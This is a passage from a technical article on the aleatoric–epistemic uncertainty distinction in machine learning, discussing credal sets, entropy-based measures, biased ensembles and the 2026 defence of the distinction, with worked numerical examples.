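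Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight to San José, and 90% of past users who wrote this meant the city in California while the rest meant the one in Costa Rica. The entropy over which city this user means is 0.325 nats. Collecting another million past requests would not reduce it, because they come from other users, but asking this user would reduce it to zero.

Someone who keeps the two kinds can treat the intended city as a missing variable, like smoking at the clinic. The 0.325 nats is then irreducible if the agent has to act on the message alone, and reducible if it can ask the user. This handles the example, but the designer still has to decide when a question is worth the user's time, and labeling the uncertainty doesn't settle that. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post by the same three researchers, finds more broadly that popular definitions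 of the two kinds contradict each other. It suggests thinking about the task and the sources of uncertainty in it.

### Sets of probability distributions

Another response keeps the two kinds of uncertainty but changes how a model represents ignorance. A second-order distribution puts a weight on every candidate prediction, so even complete ignorance must be expressed as a particular weighting. A credal set lists the candidates without weighting them. Researchers usually include all mixtures of the candidates too, so for a yes-or-no outcome the set is an interval of probabilities.

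The interval can lead to a different decision than its midpoint. The factory in the earlier example loses 10 by shipping a faulty part and 1 by scrapping a good one. Suppose it knows only that the probability of a fault is between 0.02 and 0.15. At the midpoint of 0.085, shipping has an expected loss of 0.85 and scrapping 0.915, so the factory would ship. But the expected loss could be as high as 1.5 for shipping and no higher than 0.98 for scrapping, so a cautious manager would scrap the part. Choosing the option with the best worst case is called Γ-maximin, and Mukherjee and colleagues mention it as one use for their model's intervals.

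Measuring both kinds of uncertainty from a set of probability distributions takes two entropies. The upper entropy is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set and serves as total uncertainty. The lower entropy is the lowest, and Hüllermeier describes it as a natural measure of irreducible uncertainty. One proposal measures epistemic uncertainty as the upper entropy minus the lower entropy.

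| Possible probabilities of "yes" | Upper entropy (nats) | Lower entropy (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

An untested coin now gets the largest possible epistemic value, 0.693, whereas mutual information under a uniform distribution gave only 0.193. However, the set no longer distinguishes the untested coin from the two-faced one. All mixtures of "always heads" and "always tails" also make up the interval from 0 to 1, so both coins get the same figures, even though a single toss would reveal everything about the two-faced coin.

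The bottom two rows are harder to defend. Both intervals are 0.2 wide, but the difference is 25 times larger in one than in the other. Hüllermeier says that no additive split of a credal set makes all three measures behave well, and that measures derived by subtraction performed poorly in a 2022 comparison. His group instead defines epistemic uncertainty without subtraction, as the largest possible extra loss from predicting one member of the set when another is true. With the Brier score, summed over both outcomes, this is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 for both intervals. With log loss it is 0.081 for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, but infinite for the interval from 0.8 to 1, because someone could predict an outcome with certainty and be wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty becomes a range. Hüllermeier reports strong results for these measures in selective prediction, detection of unfamiliar inputs and active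 learning.

The amount of computation depends mostly on the measure. Among the mixtures of an ensemble's predictions, the lower entropy always belongs to one of the members, because entropy is concave, so finding it takes one entropy calculation per member. The upper entropy may belong to a mixture, and finding it then means solving a small optimisation problem for each input when there are many classes. The generalised Hartley measure, which Hüllermeier also discusses, adds up a term for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which is manageable, but a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, have about 10³⁰¹, too many to calculate the measure directly from its definition. Creating the set need not take much computation, because the five modules that Mukherjee and colleagues use are small.

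### A set built from biased models

Mukherjee and colleagues call their intervals conservative, which is true with respect to the modules' disagreement, since adding a module can widen an interval but never narrow it. But the modules could still share an error, especially as they all use the same encoder's output.

Suppose five modules give probabilities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75 when the true probability is 0.95. The set runs from 0.60 to 0.75, so it excludes the true value. Its lower entropy is 0.562 nats, nearly three times the true entropy of 0.199, so the noise estimate again includes systematic error. If all five modules gave 0.70, the set would contain only one distribution, and Hüllermeier's measures assign zero epistemic uncertainty to any such set, as mutual information would.

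A credal set has an advantage over a second-order distribution if the set contains the true distribution. The true entropy then lies between the set's lower and upper entropies, and the largest possible extra loss is at least as large as the excess risk of any prediction in the set, including the part due to bias. For the interval from 0.60 to 0.95, the largest possible extra loss under the Brier score is 2 × 0.35² = 0.245. If the true probability is 0.95, a prediction of 0.70 has an excess risk of 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Mutual information offers no such guarantee, even when the true distribution is among the ensemble's members, because it is an average over them.

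It is hard to ensure that an interval contains the true probability. The interval from 0 to 1 always does, but it is useless. Johnson and colleagues showed that paired labels can supply narrower intervals that contain the true probability for a stated share of inputs, but then the protection comes from the labels. Collecting more models is a weaker safeguard. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about model averaging, which covers only the models an analyst has specified. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers' models took too little account of how the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would behave at temperatures below the calibrated range. Using fifty such models would not have closed this gap.

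### The defence of two kinds

Several critics of the distinction are also among its firmest defenders. Sale and Hüllermeier helped to write the axioms that mutual information violates, and Kotelevskii and Panov derived a family of rival measures. In 2026 the four published *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. Alamri and colleagues quote their argument that the distinction's alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

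In Alamri and colleagues' summary, the argument starts from a stated modelling setup, which includes what the user can change. The user may be able to add data or input variables, or use a richer class of models. Uncertainty that these changes could remove is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. Sale and colleagues conclude that recent criticism applies to particular formulas or unstated assumptions. They include in this criticism the complaint by Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, that the two words have to cover too many concepts.

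Some of the objections do fit this description. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues say that even in simple linear regression, total uncertainty does not split additively into noise and estimation error. They measure uncertainty by the width of a prediction interval. Suppose we predict a new observation from the average of ten others, with a noise variance of 1. The variances of the noise and the estimation error, 1 and 0.1, add up to the total variance of 1.1. The interval's width is proportional to √1.1, or 1.049, while the two parts taken separately would give 1 and 0.316, which add up to 1.316.

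The clinic example applies the argument to a missing variable and a bad model together. Suppose the clinic's model is a straight line in age, fitted to enough records that more would barely change it, and it predicts 13 days for 60-year-olds instead of 12. The expected squared error is then 14 + 1² = 15.

| What the clinic can change | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| The number of records | 0 | 15 |
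| The number of records and the type of model | 1 | 14 |
| The number of records, the type of model and the questions on its form | 5 | 10 |

The lines in such an ensemble would all predict 13 days, and the ensemble would give a noise variance of 15 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. Sale and colleagues can therefore say that, for approximation error, this result is correct for the narrow question in the top row, and that the mistake is to read it as if it belonged to a lower row.

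### Bias under any setup

Estimation bias can't be excused in the same way. For the regularised average of ten observations, the squared bias was 0.25 when the true mean was 1. Ninety more observations with the same penalty would cut it to 0.008. More data of the same kind removes nearly all of this error, so it is epistemic even in the narrowest setup. An ensemble whose members all compute that average from the same ten observations would still give an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

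Sale and colleagues could rightly call this a flaw of the ensemble. The argument by Jiménez and colleagues even depends on the distinction, since a method can overestimate aleatoric uncertainty only if aleatoric uncertainty has a correct value, which paired outcomes can recover. But "particular" understates how many frameworks fail, because the omission affects every method that works only from a second-order distribution, as most methods in use do.

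### What "aleatoric" means under the defence

Stating the setup also resolves the conflict that Young proved between mutual information and reducibility by more data. In the noiseless version of the hidden coin, more of the same data cannot reduce the uncertainty, but one label from the query's region can. Mutual information is therefore the right measure only for someone who can obtain such a label. Young's three-way division gives each kind of epistemic uncertainty its own name, so it can describe both cases.

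Under this defence, "aleatoric" no longer means chance. The hidden coin has already landed and the label it determines is no longer random, yet the first person has to call the uncertainty aleatoric. In the top row of the clinic example, 1 of the 15 is counted as irreducible although it comes from a line in the wrong place. The defence works if epistemic uncertainty is defined as whatever one can reduce, but not under the other common definition, ignorance of the true outcome probabilities. Under that definition, the error of the line is epistemic no matter what the clinic can afford.

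The relative reading also has a limit in fundamental physics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that some randomness is built into the underlying theory, unlike that of a die roll, and the word "aleatoric" covers both kinds.

Active learning is the best case for calling the distinction indispensable. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) in which labelling the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty beat both random choice and choice by entropy, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty didn't help. Anyone choosing what to label has to separate uncertainty that a label could reduce from uncertainty that it couldn't, but they could do this without either term by calculating the expected uncertainty reduction from each possible label.

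Alamri and colleagues accept that the terms are meaningful when the learning scenario is precisely specified, but object that the literature uses them in too many senses. So it helps to report the setup with any uncertainty figure. A manager who hears that the clinic's reducible uncertainty is zero may decide that nothing can be done, even though a better model and one question about smoking would remove a third of the error.
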